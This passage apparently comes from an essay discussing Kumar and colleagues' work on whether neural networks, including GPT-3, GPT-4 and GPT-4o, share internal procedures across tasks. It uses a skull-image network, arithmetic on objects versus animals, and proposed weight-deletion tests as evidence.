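The skull is an unusually bad case for standard training. The network trained on every point of its only picture, so it never had to handle anything new and gained nothing by using one part for both sides. A language model can't train on every sentence. In the experiments with withheld combinations described earlier, networks came to share parts when their training data were varied enough. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then very many, to see whether it eventually unifies them, but they leave this experiment to others.

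The cause of the disorder is also uncertain. The bred skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so the order in which a network learns things may matter. Language models learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that this leads them to develop separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus. This explanation is plausible, but the skull comparison doesn't test it.

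Their evidence about language models is mostly uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. This suggests that it did not use one procedure for both, although the word "geese" could have interfered with a shared procedure. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. It changed "am" to "are" after replacing "I" with "you", so a tendency to write grammatically may explain the failure better than a lack of shared parts.

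GPT-4 got the sum about animals right. Kumar and colleagues say that it may have unified its arithmetic, or may only have learned enough separate methods to cover the gaps. They are right that correct answers don't show which. But if wrong answers count as evidence of fracture and right answers don't count against it, behaviour alone can't refute the fracture hypothesis.

Deleting weights could show whether a model uses the same procedure to add pencils and chickens. A researcher could find the weights the model needs for adding pencils, delete them, and ask it to add chickens. If the model can then add neither but can still describe pencils and chickens and compare their sizes, it probably uses one procedure for both. If it fails only at adding pencils, it has at least partly separate procedures, or a backup for chickens that the deletion missed. Varying a single weight would probably reveal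 much less than it did with the skull, because most of what a large language model does depends on a great many weights.
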